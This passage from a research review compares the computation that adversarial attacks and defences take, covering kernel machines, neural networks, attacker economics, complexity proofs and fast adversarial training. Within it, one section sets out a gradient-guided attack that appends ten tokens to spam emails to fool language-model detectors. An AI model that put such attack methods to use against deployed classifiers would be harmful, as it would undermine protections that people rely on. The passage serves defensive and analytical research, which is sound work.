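Much of the difference in the table comes from comparing retraining with adversarial training. A defender can instead train a kernel machine as one trains a network. The training examples stay fixed as the stored points, and gradient descent adjusts their weights while K attack steps alter each input. Each training or attack step then takes about s·p operations. This factor cancels as c did, so the gap is again E·n·(K + 1)/I and is the same for both families when they use equal numbers of epochs and steps.

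Kernel machines and neural networks may not need the same number of epochs. Plain gradient descent is slow on kernel machines because a few very steep directions limit the step size, while most directions are nearly flat. EigenPro, a solver that Siyuan Ma and Mikhail Belkin introduced in 2017, corrects the gradient along the steepest directions so that it can safely take larger steps and needs fewer epochs. If 10 epochs were enough, adversarial training would have a gap of 48,000. Under retraining, if each fit takes about 10·n²·p operations, the fits would come to 15,000 after one round and 276,000 after ten, compared with 6.1 million for the exact solver. However, ten epochs is an assumption, and Ma and Belkin built EigenPro for ordinary training, where the inputs don't change between steps.

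Exact solvers also run out of memory. The table of similarities between all pairs of 60,000 examples takes about 29 gigabytes at standard precision, and after ten rounds of retraining it would take 3.5 terabytes. Random features avoid the table by replacing the kernel with M randomly chosen cosine functions of the input. For any two inputs, the products of these functions' values average to roughly the kernel's value, and the model becomes linear in the M function values.

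This greatly reduces the number of operations in ordinary training. The defender computes the features once, which takes n·M·p operations, and each epoch then takes only about n·M. An attack step takes M·p, since the attacker has to recompute the features whenever the input moves. The gap for ordinary training in the example is about 680, whatever the value of M. Adversarial training loses the advantage because its inputs move as well, so the defender has to recompute the features at every step. The gap returns to 480,000 and the defence overhead is about 700, compared with 8 for the network. A faster method of ordinary training can therefore greatly increase the defence overhead without adding any operations to adversarial training.

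*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) avoids the repeated search by moving the perturbation into the feature space, where a formula gives the worst case. Each training step then draws one random example and one random feature. The paper reports that this reduces the computation from O(n²d) to O(td), where d is the number of input features and t the number of steps. The total for training is nearer t²d/2, because each step evaluates the current model, which has gained a feature in every earlier step. A total of O(td) would mean that the whole training run took less computation than a single 100-step attack, since one gradient on the finished model already takes about td operations. With the larger total, training takes about t/(2I) times as much computation as an attack of I steps, or 300 times for a single pass through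 60,000 examples and a 100-step attack. This ratio is still far below 480,000, though more passes would raise it, and the method gives a different kind of protection from training on altered inputs.

### When spending is equal

The defender trains once per model, while the attacker must compute an attack for every input. If no other operations are counted, the two sides' totals are equal when the number of inputs reaches the ratio of training operations to the operations for attacking one input. In the example, this happens at 480,000 inputs for the network. For the kernel machine, counting only the fits, it happens at 69,000 inputs after one round of retraining and at 6.1 million after ten. A spammer might send that many messages in a short time, but someone forging a single document never will. If the defender trains a new model every three months, the count starts again each time.

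The number of operations an attacker needs depends on what the attacker knows. The table uses the example network, for which the defender runs 48 million pairs of passes.

| Attacker | Cost before the first input | Cost per input | Inputs at equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weights, 100 steps | 0 | 100 | 480,000 |
| Has the weights, 10 steps | 0 | 10 | 4.8 million |
| Trains a substitute model, 100 steps | 6 million | 100 | 420,000 |
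| Makes 5,000 queries per input | 0 | 1,667 | 28,800 |
| Builds one perturbation from 100 inputs | 10,000 | almost 0 | never |

*Costs are in pairs of forward and backward passes. A query takes one forward pass, counted as a third of a pair.*

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute (or surrogate) model and attack that instead. The altered inputs often transfer, meaning that they also fool the real model. Training the substitute adds relatively little computation for an attacker with hundreds of thousands of inputs. For an attacker with only one input, it raises the total from 100 pairs of passes to just over 6 million, and the defender then does only 8 times as much computation as the attacker, rather than 480,000 times. An attacker who downloads a suitable model, or uses one substitute against many victims, avoids most of that extra computation. Some models are also easy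 to copy. Meyers and colleagues cite work by Florian Tramèr and others in which an attacker recovers p + 1 unknown parameters by querying the model's confidence on p + 1 random inputs. For a linear model of the images in the example, that would take 785 queries.

Attackers can also search by querying the real model. This brings equal spending much closer, and the attacker may have to pay a fee for each query while the defender's computer processes it. Queries can expose the attacker too, so Meyers and colleagues expect attackers to prefer making few. They estimate the number an attacker needs as I·m·(1 − e), where e is now the error rate of a system that detects hostile queries. The formula can't be right as it stands, because it implies that I·m queries would beat a perfect detector (e = 0), when no number should be enough.

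A universal perturbation is one change that fools the model on many different inputs. *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples* (2020) describes a way to build one from only a few inputs. After that, attacking another input takes one addition, so the attacker's total computation never catches up with the defender's. If the attacker in the table uses 10,000 pairs of passes to build the perturbation, the cost gap stays at about 4,800 no matter how many inputs are attacked. However, a universal perturbation usually fools the model less often than one made for each input. Mummadi (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training protects better against universal perturbations than against individual ones, and that the universal ones that still fooled the trained model were clearly visible.

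The attacker's total computation can match the defender's after far fewer attacks when adversarial training is a short addition to an existing model. Howe and colleagues used 0.001% of the computation of pretraining, the initial training on general text, to defend language models that detect spam email. Their attack appends ten tokens to the message and uses gradients to choose replacements for them. An attack using about a millionth of the pretraining computation on each message succeeded half the time before the defence and less than 10% of the time after it. The defence therefore took about as much computation as ten such attacks, or about a million if pretraining is counted as part of the defence. Both figures are approximate, as Howe and colleagues had to correct an error in their compute estimates for these models by hand.

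Howe and colleagues also measured something close to matching cost: how much more computation the attacker needed, at each model size, to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender trained for longer. When the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. The attacker therefore had the advantage at a fixed model size, even though attack and defence started out using similar amounts of computation. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attack could eventually require more computation than defence if the trend continues.

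According to Meyers's thesis, attackers can compromise neural networks that cost several dollars to train "for mere pennies". The ratio would be perhaps a few hundred, but it means little unless we know how many inputs the pennies pay for.

### Costs other than computation

Engineering effort can easily outweigh the computation. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that most of the effort falls on defenders. A researcher can demonstrate an attack on one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work against attackers who adapt to it and has to fit into a system that people use. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite a survey of 28 companies in which only 6 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Attackers also have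 to learn about the target and write the attack however many inputs they alter, so those who alter only a few do the most work per input.

Altering the input may cost the attacker money. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) measures the perturbation budget by what an attacker would have to spend to change records in fraud and credit data. When the defender trained against attackers with a given budget, only attacks that cost more than that budget were profitable. When the defender assumed a budget of 10 but the attacker had 1,000, the attacker made a high profit. A successful defence of this kind makes each attack more expensive, even if finding it takes no more computation.

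Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, analyse the choice as a game in which both sides have initial costs, costs for each input, and rewards. An attacker gains by attacking whenever the chance of success exceeds

(O + L) / (G + L),

where O is the cost of an attempt, G the gain from success and L the loss from failure. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent, success brings ten dollars and failure costs nothing else, one success in 10,000 attempts is enough. In most cases, then, a small saving in the attacker's computation would not change the decision.

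On the defender's side, Samsinger and colleagues assume that the initial cost is the same for every model, so their game leaves out the extra cost of adversarial training. They justify this for cases in which setting up the training process costs much more than running it. Adversarial training changes the weights and not the architecture, so the defended and undefended models also need about the same computation to classify an input. Some other defences classify each input many times with random changes, which adds computation for every input. The game therefore compares the models only on accuracy. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by a and raises robust accuracy by r, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds a/(a + r). For the colour-photograph network of Mądry and colleagues, Samsinger and colleagues put this share at about 17%. They think the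 real share will often be much lower, perhaps 1%, and that a rational defender might then leave the model undefended even though the attacker always attacks.

*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, adds measurements of the computation used by three architectures, two training procedures and four attacks. In many settings, the attacker did best with methods that need little computation and that researchers had dismissed as impractical, including universal perturbations and transferred attacks with few steps. The defender did best by hiding as much as possible about the system, which forces the attacker to spend computation on a substitute model or on queries. These account for the largest changes in the table above for someone with few inputs.

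Raff and colleagues do include the extra training cost. They write that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and cite Mądry and colleagues. The inner maximisation alone can't account for that, since seven attack steps multiply the cost by at most 8. A larger model or repeated training runs would have to supply the rest. In their calculation, with A for the ordinary model's accuracy, q for the share of attacked inputs, z for the accuracy lost through the defence and P for the extra training cost per prediction, defence pays if the cost of an error exceeds

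P / (A·q − z).

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model stops them all. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1,000 and lowers accuracy from 95% to 94%, and that 2% of inputs are attacked. Over a million predictions, the extra training is worth the money if each error costs more than 11 cents. Over a thousand predictions, each error would have to cost more than $111.

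The formula does not apply when the accuracy loss z is larger than A·q, because the defence then causes more errors than it prevents. Mądry and colleagues' network lost 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy, so attackers would have to alter more than 8.3% of inputs before its defence was worth having, even if the extra training took no operations.

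## Proofs about the difficulty of attack and robust training

Operation counts apply to particular algorithms, so a better algorithm can change the comparison, as the choice of kernel solver showed. Complexity theorists try to prove how hard a problem is for every possible algorithm. Their theorems describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, so they can't give the difference in running time between robust training and attack in seconds. They could still show that robust training is harder than attack and that no better algorithm will change this.

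### "There exists" and "for all"

The formula (a or b) and (not a or not b), where a and b can each be true or false, is true when a is true and b is false. Two variables have four possible combinations of values, but n variables have 2ⁿ, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a suitable combination, or rules one out, for every formula. Checking a given combination is quick. The class NP contains problems that ask whether some answer passes a quick check, where "quick" means polynomial time: the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Deciding whether some combination makes a formula true is the standard NP-complete problem.

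Now suppose that a defender chooses a, an attacker then chooses b, and the defender wants the formula to be false. The defender needs an a that makes the formula false for every b. No such a exists for the formula above, because the attacker can always make it true by picking the opposite of a. For (a or b) and (a or not b), the defender can set a to false, because b would then have to be both true and false. Knowing the right a no longer makes the check quick, since one still has to rule out every b.

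Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma-two-P"), which includes all of NP. More alternations of "there exists" and "for all" give further classes, which together form the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists believe that each level is strictly larger than the one below, but nobody has proved it. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all higher levels would equal them too.

An attack succeeds if some change within the budget alters the label. Robust training succeeds if there exist weights such that, for all changes within the budget, the label stays the same. In Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial training, the min over weights corresponds to "there exist weights" and the max over changes corresponds to "for all changes".

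### From formulas to networks

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that attack is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from the function max(0, z). They also proved that finding weights that make such a network robust on even one input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. They assume that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as digital images do.

Attack is in NP because anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network on it. To show that attack is also NP-hard, Marro and Lombardi turn any logical formula into a network with one input feature per variable. Every feature of the original input is 0.5 and the budget is 0.5 in the max norm, so the attacker can move each feature anywhere between 0 and 1. A feature counts as true if it is above 0.5 and false otherwise. A few ReLU units can act as a sharp threshold at this precision,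 and thresholds can compute "and", "or" and "not". The network therefore outputs class 1 when the formula is true and class 0 when it is false. An extra rule puts the original input in class 0.

For the first formula above, moving the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) makes a true and b false, which changes the class. In general, an adversarial example exists exactly when some combination of true and false values makes the formula true. A fast method that always correctly determined whether an adversarial example exists could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

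For robust training, Marro and Lombardi use the same construction but turn some variables into weights. In the example, the defender sets a as a weight of 0 or 1, and the attacker controls b through the input. The network is robust when no b makes the formula true, so a robust weight exists exactly when there is an a such that, for all b, the formula is false. Both weights fail for the first formula, but a weight of 0 works for the second. The second quantifier is needed because the attacker chooses the input after the defender has fixed the weights.

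This limits what adversarial training can guarantee, even with a perfect inner maximisation. If a trainer could always find robust weights with a polynomial number of calls to a flawless attack that took no computation, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Wurm (2026) makes the same argument in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* about detecting a hidden trigger in a network, a problem that is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

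### What the theorems leave open

Marro and Lombardi's result on robust training depends on restricting the defender to a list of valid weights, which are 0 and 1 in the proof. They don't require the network to be accurate, so a defender free to choose any weights could make an ordinary network perfectly robust on any one input by giving every input the same class, though that network would be useless. Real defenders have more freedom than the theorem allows but must also classify many examples correctly, so they face a different problem.

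Continuous weights also change the complexity classification. Unknown weights multiply the unknown values passing through the network, so the conditions become polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Wurm studied repairing a network by changing a limited number of its weights so that it behaves safely on all permitted inputs. If the new weights come from a finite grid, this problem is in Σ₂ᴾ. If they can be any real numbers, Wurm places it in a corresponding class of problems about real numbers and conjectures that it is among the hardest in that class.

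The theorems also don't show that robust training takes more computation than ordinary training, because ordinary training is hard too. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), training even the simplest neural networks to the best possible weights is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether real numbers exist that satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. This class includes all of NP. People still train networks in practice because they settle for good weights instead of the best ones.

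These are all worst-case results. The networks in the proofs compute logical formulas, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to attack or defend. There is some evidence that the hardness doesn't depend on carefully tuned weights. Wurm describes a 2026 theorem by Mojtaba Soltanalian about ReLU networks with small random noise added to every weight. Checking exactly whether such a network meets its specification is still hard, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

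The theorems also cover only exact attacks, and an attacker doesn't need a method that always works. Marro and Lombardi ran seven simple attacks, including PGD, on about 2,250 images from each of two standard sets, and compared the nearest adversarial example found with the true nearest one from an exact solver. Together, the attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% for handwritten digits and 2.2% for colour photographs. A quicker version did about as well and took some eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment with the exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours. The networks were small, with at most about 80,000 weights, and the averages leave out the 12% and 16% of cases in which the solver didn't find the optimum.

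Even when the budget is fixed, a more exact attack can still find many adversarial examples that a single PGD attack misses. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, attacked an adversarially trained two-layer network with a slower method based on convex optimisation. It fooled the network on 244 of 800 digits on which PGD had failed, but each optimisation took about 200 seconds.

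Marro and Lombardi suggest that their asymmetry explains why attackers have broken so many published defences. They point out that "there exists, for all" formulas are much harder to solve in practice than "there exists" formulas, even for good solvers. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem can't explain why some defences failed and others didn't. It applies to adversarial training as much as to any other way of choosing weights, yet adversarially trained networks mostly held up in Croce and Hein's tests.

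### Kernel machines with a polynomial kernel

Marro and Lombardi extend both theorems from ReLU networks to the set of all classifiers that run in polynomial time, which includes kernel machines. For kernel machines, the extension gives only upper limits. Given the same fixed precision, attacking a kernel machine is in NP, and choosing robust weights for it is in Σ₂ᴾ. The extension doesn't show that kernel machines are as hard to attack or defend as ReLU networks, because a set of problems is hard if it contains some hard members, and the hard members here are ReLU networks. The set also includes the linear classifier, for which a formula gives the best attack.

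To learn more, we have to look at narrower classes. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) lists the polynomial kernel, K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + c)ᵈ, among the most commonly used kernels. With d = 2, the kernel machine's output is a quadratic polynomial in the features. If c is positive and there are enough stored points, it can be any quadratic polynomial. Theorists call a classifier that takes the sign of such a polynomial a degree-2 polynomial threshold function.

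Awasthi and colleagues showed that exact attack on these classifiers is NP-hard. Their approximate attack runs in polynomial time and either finds an adversarial example within a larger budget or proves that none exists within the original one. The larger budget exceeds the original by a factor proportional to √(log n), where n is the number of features. For a thousand features, √(log n) is about 2.6.

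The attack can also be used for robust training. For any one altered input, the output is a linear function of the polynomial's coefficients, so classifying that input correctly is a single linear constraint on them. The training algorithm picks coefficients and attacks every training example. Each successful attack reveals a constraint that those coefficients violate, and the algorithm rules out all coefficients that violate it. A standard method for convex problems needs only polynomially many rounds, so robust training takes polynomially many attacks. The result is robust to a budget smaller by the same factor of about √(log n).

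Without that loss, robust training is also hard. Even if some quadratic classifier has zero robust error at the stated budget, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a quadratic classifier with robust error below one quarter, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. To rule out the constant classifier, which is robust on a single point, Awasthi and colleagues constructed a set of about n² labelled points that only quadratics close to a chosen one can classify correctly. Their theorem doesn't require a list of permitted weights, so it is more convincing than Marro and Lombardi's as a statement about training.

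Ordinary training takes polynomial time in this setting, because linear programming can find a quadratic that classifies all the examples correctly if one exists. So defence overhead can provably grow faster than any polynomial for a model that a kernel machine can represent.

### Halfspaces

A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a linear boundary, and theorists also use the word for a linear classifier. When some halfspace classifies every example robustly, Awasthi and colleagues' method finds one with the same budget in polynomial time. Noisy labels make the problem much harder. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies the case where the trainer must output a halfspace even though none fits all the data. An input is robust to a budget γ when it lies more than γ from the boundary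 on the correct side, so robust training amounts to the older problem of learning with a margin.

Finding the best robust halfspace is intractable, so Diakonikolas and colleagues accepted a slightly smaller budget, say 0.9γ, and an error up to 1.1 times the best possible. With inputs scaled to lie in a unit ball and d features, their running times are

2^O(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε) for the Euclidean norm,

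d^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) for the max norm,

where ε is the extra error they allow. Halving the budget multiplies either exponent by about four. For the max norm, they proved that no algorithm of this kind can do much better, under the assumption that even approximate solutions to logical formulas take exponential time. The same researchers had found a nearly matching limit for the Euclidean norm in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019).

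The gap in computation between training and attack looks enormous because a formula gives the attack, but most of the difficulty of training comes from the noisy labels. With an attack budget of zero, the problem becomes ordinary learning of a halfspace from noisy labels, which is already NP-hard. Training time also rises as the budget shrinks, whereas one would expect it to fall if the attacker were causing the difficulty.

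Robustness may take almost no extra time if the inputs are well behaved. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) assumes inputs from a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. The best ordinary method fits a high-degree polynomial, which can be as accurate as a halfspace but still easy to fool. Lange and Vasilyan limit how often random noise may change the polynomial's label, then change the finished classifier's label wherever random changes to the input would usually flip it. The running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for the ordinary method if one ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent.

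The attacker's budget can also determine whether robust training is feasible. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a result by Gourdeau and others on rules of the form "features 2, 5 and 9 are all present". These rules can be learned robustly when the number of features the attacker can flip grows in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of features, but not when it grows any faster.

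### Whether any theorem separates the two families

| Model | Exact attack | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace, clean labels | Formula | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Halfspace, noisy labels | Formula | NP-hard | Intractable |
| Quadratic classifier, clean labels | NP-hard | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, with restricted weights |

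*Training means finding the best model of the given kind, without approximation.*

No published theorem seems to show that robust training is harder, relative to attack, for neural networks than for kernel machines. The contrast between quadratic classifiers and ReLU networks comes closest. Polynomially many exact attacks are enough to train a robust quadratic classifier, but they aren't enough for ReLU networks with restricted weights unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

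The method for quadratics should also work for other kernel machines whose stored points stay fixed, since their output is linear in the weights α and the robust training problem is convex. Awasthi and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over directly to two-layer networks, because the constraints on the weights no longer form a convex set. This suggests a real difference between the families but doesn't prove one. Marro and Lombardi's restriction to weights of 0 and 1 would destroy convexity in a kernel machine too, so the two results concern different training problems. The difference also wouldn't apply to all neural networks, because if a trainer freezes the hidden layers and fits only the output weights, the output is linear in those weights. None of these results establishes how hard it is to attack a Gaussian kernel machine exactly.

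### Tasks that are hard for every learner

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers four explanations for the lack of robust classifiers. They may not exist, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

Of these, data seems the weakest general explanation. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that the worst-case number of examples needed for robust learning is at most a constant factor larger than for ordinary learning. Particular tasks can still need many more, and Awasthi and colleagues cite one where a single example is enough for ordinary learning but not for robust learning. Model size is another possible obstacle. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that a ReLU network needs significantly more weights to memorise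 its training data robustly as the budget grows relative to the distance between differently labelled examples. But a larger network doesn't by itself widen the cost gap, as the operation counts showed.

Bubeck and colleagues favoured the computational explanation and constructed a task to support it. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a stronger version, in which the classifier has to tell truly random bits from the output of a generator based on a large product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can classify the inputs quickly and robustly, even against changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than chance from examples alone.

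The construction then adds one more feature that reveals the label. Ordinary learning becomes trivial because a classifier can rely on that feature, but robust learning stays as hard as before because an attacker can erase it with a small change. The defence overhead is therefore larger than any polynomial for both neural networks and kernel machines.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) extended this line of work. According to Marro and Lombardi, it found tasks on which reaching 99% robust accuracy is as hard as recovering a hidden rule from noisy parity checks, another problem that cryptographers rely on. Diakonikolas and colleagues object that such tasks are artificial and don't correspond to natural kinds of classifier. People don't need to classify the output of a random number generator, and photographs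 or emails might pose no comparable problem. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen have proved that some stable networks exist but can't be computed by any algorithm, which is a different kind of barrier.

### When the hard problem falls to the attacker

Cryptography can also protect the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes a defence that Garg and others built from digital signatures in 2020. Honest inputs carry a valid signature, and an attacker who alters an input can't produce a valid signature for the altered version in polynomial time. The classifier is therefore robust against attackers with realistic computing power, although an attacker with unlimited power could defeat any classifier for the task. The defence requires an honest source that can sign the inputs, which a spam filter usually doesn't have. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier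 identified other settings in which polynomial-time attackers do as well as unlimited ones.

Marro and Lombardi reversed the asymmetry they had found with a defence called Counter-Attack, which works at prediction time and doesn't change the weights. The defender attacks each input with budget ε. If the attack changes the label, the defender flags the input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise, the defender keeps the classifier's answer.

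This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker moves an honest input x to x′, within ε of x, and the label changes. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so an exact check on x′ will find that the label can change. The check therefore catches every attack within ε, for any classifier.

An attacker with a budget larger than ε has a harder problem than usual, because they must find an altered input that gets the wrong label and shares that label with every input within ε of it. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The defender only has to check whether any input within ε of the one received has a different label, which is an ordinary attack problem, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy. They concede that fooling the system is probably easy in practice if the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

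An exact check for a nearby change of label may take exponential time. PGD is faster, but it can miss such a change, and an attacker can look for inputs on which it does. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes a tool that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the label. A defender who flagged every input without a proof would let no attack through but would also flag some safe inputs. The paper gives the example of a classifier with four support vectors that is robust at the input in question, though simple interval bounds can't prove it.

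Counter-Attack also flags legitimate inputs that lie close to the boundary. On an undefended network it would flag most of them, so Marro and Lombardi recommend it as an addition to robust training rather than a replacement. The defender then has to run the check for every prediction. At two forward passes per attack step, a 100-step check makes each prediction take about 200 times as much computation. With the 60,000 digits and 100 epochs of the earlier worked example, the checks would use as much computation as all of adversarial training after about half a million inputs, most of them probably from honest users.

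## Measured costs for neural networks

Several groups have timed adversarial training on neural networks, and their results roughly agree with the operation counts. For Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training of a large network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps per update took 5,418 minutes, a defence overhead of 6.9. The earlier counts gave overheads of 8 and 5.7 for seven steps.

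### Faster adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training took 785 minutes on the same network. It repeated each batch eight times and made one-eighth as many passes through the data, so the defence overhead was about 1. Robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was about 46%, as it was after full PGD training.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, returned to the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, for which the factor K + 1 is only 2. Networks trained with single-step attacks had usually failed against PGD, but Wong and colleagues found that the method could work if each attack started from a random point within the budget. They reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, compared with about ten hours for free training. Much of that difference came from a shorter training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Both would also speed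 up ordinary training, so the defence overhead fell by less than the hundredfold reduction in training time.

Methods can be compared fairly only if they use the same network, schedule and data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times, for 100 epochs each time. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. The table shows some of their results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combined test.

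| Method | Training time (s) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6,954 | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| Free | 1,979 | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| Single-step, plain | 1,996 | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| Single-step, random start | 1,902 | 77.7% | 43.1% |
| FGSM-RS-CS (single-step, fastest) | 1,824 | 80.5% | 48.6% |
| LIET (single-step) | 2,605 | 80.7% | 50.0% |

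Pan and Yao didn't time ordinary training, but their figures allow an estimate, because each attack step should add about the same time. PGD training took 4,958 seconds longer than plain single-step training. If it used ten steps, each step adds about 550 seconds, and ordinary training would take about 1,450 seconds. The defence overhead would then be 4.8 for PGD and 1.3 for the fastest method. With seven steps, the overheads would be 5.9 and 1.6.

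The single-step methods save this time with little loss of robustness. LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a percentage point of the best PGD result and took 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it scored 19.9% against PGD's 19.8% and took 40% as long. But GradAlign, a single-step method that penalises differences between gradients at neighbouring inputs, took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10 and was slower than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

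Of the improvements in the table, weight averaging adds the least training time, and it does not change the attack. It keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the final model. It increased PGD training time by 1% and robust accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but lowered clean accuracy by 3 points.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through a run of single-step training, a network can abruptly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD while still withstanding the single-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced it with plain single-step training on CIFAR-10. Around the twentieth epoch, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

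Pan then repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the single-step attack and PGD, which is 1 for identical directions, also dropped from 0.82 to 0. The training attack no longer found harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean inputs.

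In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the fixed size of the attack step. A network can learn to handle changes of exactly that size without becoming robust to smaller ones. One network they trained at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale withstood single steps of size 6 but often failed at size 2. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the problem to the narrow range of directions that a single step produces. The two explanations are compatible, because in both the training attack covers too little of the space within the budget.

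Training doesn't recover by itself after the collapse because the training loss has almost no slope to move the weights back. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their values after the collapse, and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the line, while robust accuracy fell 69–77% from its starting value.

The running average remained robust throughout the collapse. Pan's remedy is to test robustness on held-out images after every epoch and replace the weights with their average if robustness has dropped by more than a set threshold. Pan combined this with a single-step method that needs three forward passes per update. The combination used about half the computation of PGD training, matched its result on CIFAR-10 (50.45% against 50.49%) and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR-100. Its overhead is higher than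 that of the fastest methods in the table, but no run collapsed. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, so a defender would need two runs on average to get one usable network, which doubles the defence overhead.

The defender also has to notice the collapse, which is easy to miss with a weak test. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, robust accuracy was still 86% under a three-step PGD attack. Pan and Yao's results for ELLE, another single-step method, probably contain a similar case. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 across three runs, which fits two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under ten-step PGD, however, the average and spread imply that no run scored below about 46%. Pan and Yao used ten-step PGD to choose which weights to keep, so they could not have rejected the bad run this way.

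Tuning also takes computation that is easy to overlook. Teymourian and colleagues tested earlier single-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, with the settings that had worked best elsewhere. N-FGSM, which adds more random noise before the attack step, had 1.9% robust accuracy there, although it is reliable on CIFAR-10. Their own method reached 35.5%. It compares the gradient from the attack step with the input gradient that the weight update already produces, and shortens the next attack step if the two disagree. This adds almost no computation. They found no settings for the older methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10, so a defender with new data might need several training runs to get one that works.

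An overhead of 1.3 to 1.6 is therefore realistic for a dataset when good settings are already known. On new data, PGD training may take less computation in total because it is much less likely to collapse.

### The TRASH score

Defence overhead leaves out the attacker. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, proposed a score that compares training time with attack time. The group includes all three authors of the support vector machine experiment. Their score is

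TRASH = training time per training example / expected survival time under attack.

Survival time, a term from medicine and engineering, here means how long an attack runs before the network misclassifies an input. Meyers and colleagues fitted a curve S(t), the probability that the network has not failed after t seconds of attack, and took the area under the curve as the expected survival time. They call a network "broken" if its score is above 1, which means it takes less time to attack than to train.

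One study tested residual networks with 18 to 152 layers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It trained them for 10 to 100 epochs and ran six kinds of attack, each on 100 images at a time. The four defences added noise to the training images, added noise to the outputs, reduced the colour depth of the images, or withheld the prediction when the network's confidence was low. No defence consistently beat the undefended network. Most attacks fooled the networks on roughly 75% of images even in the defender's best case.

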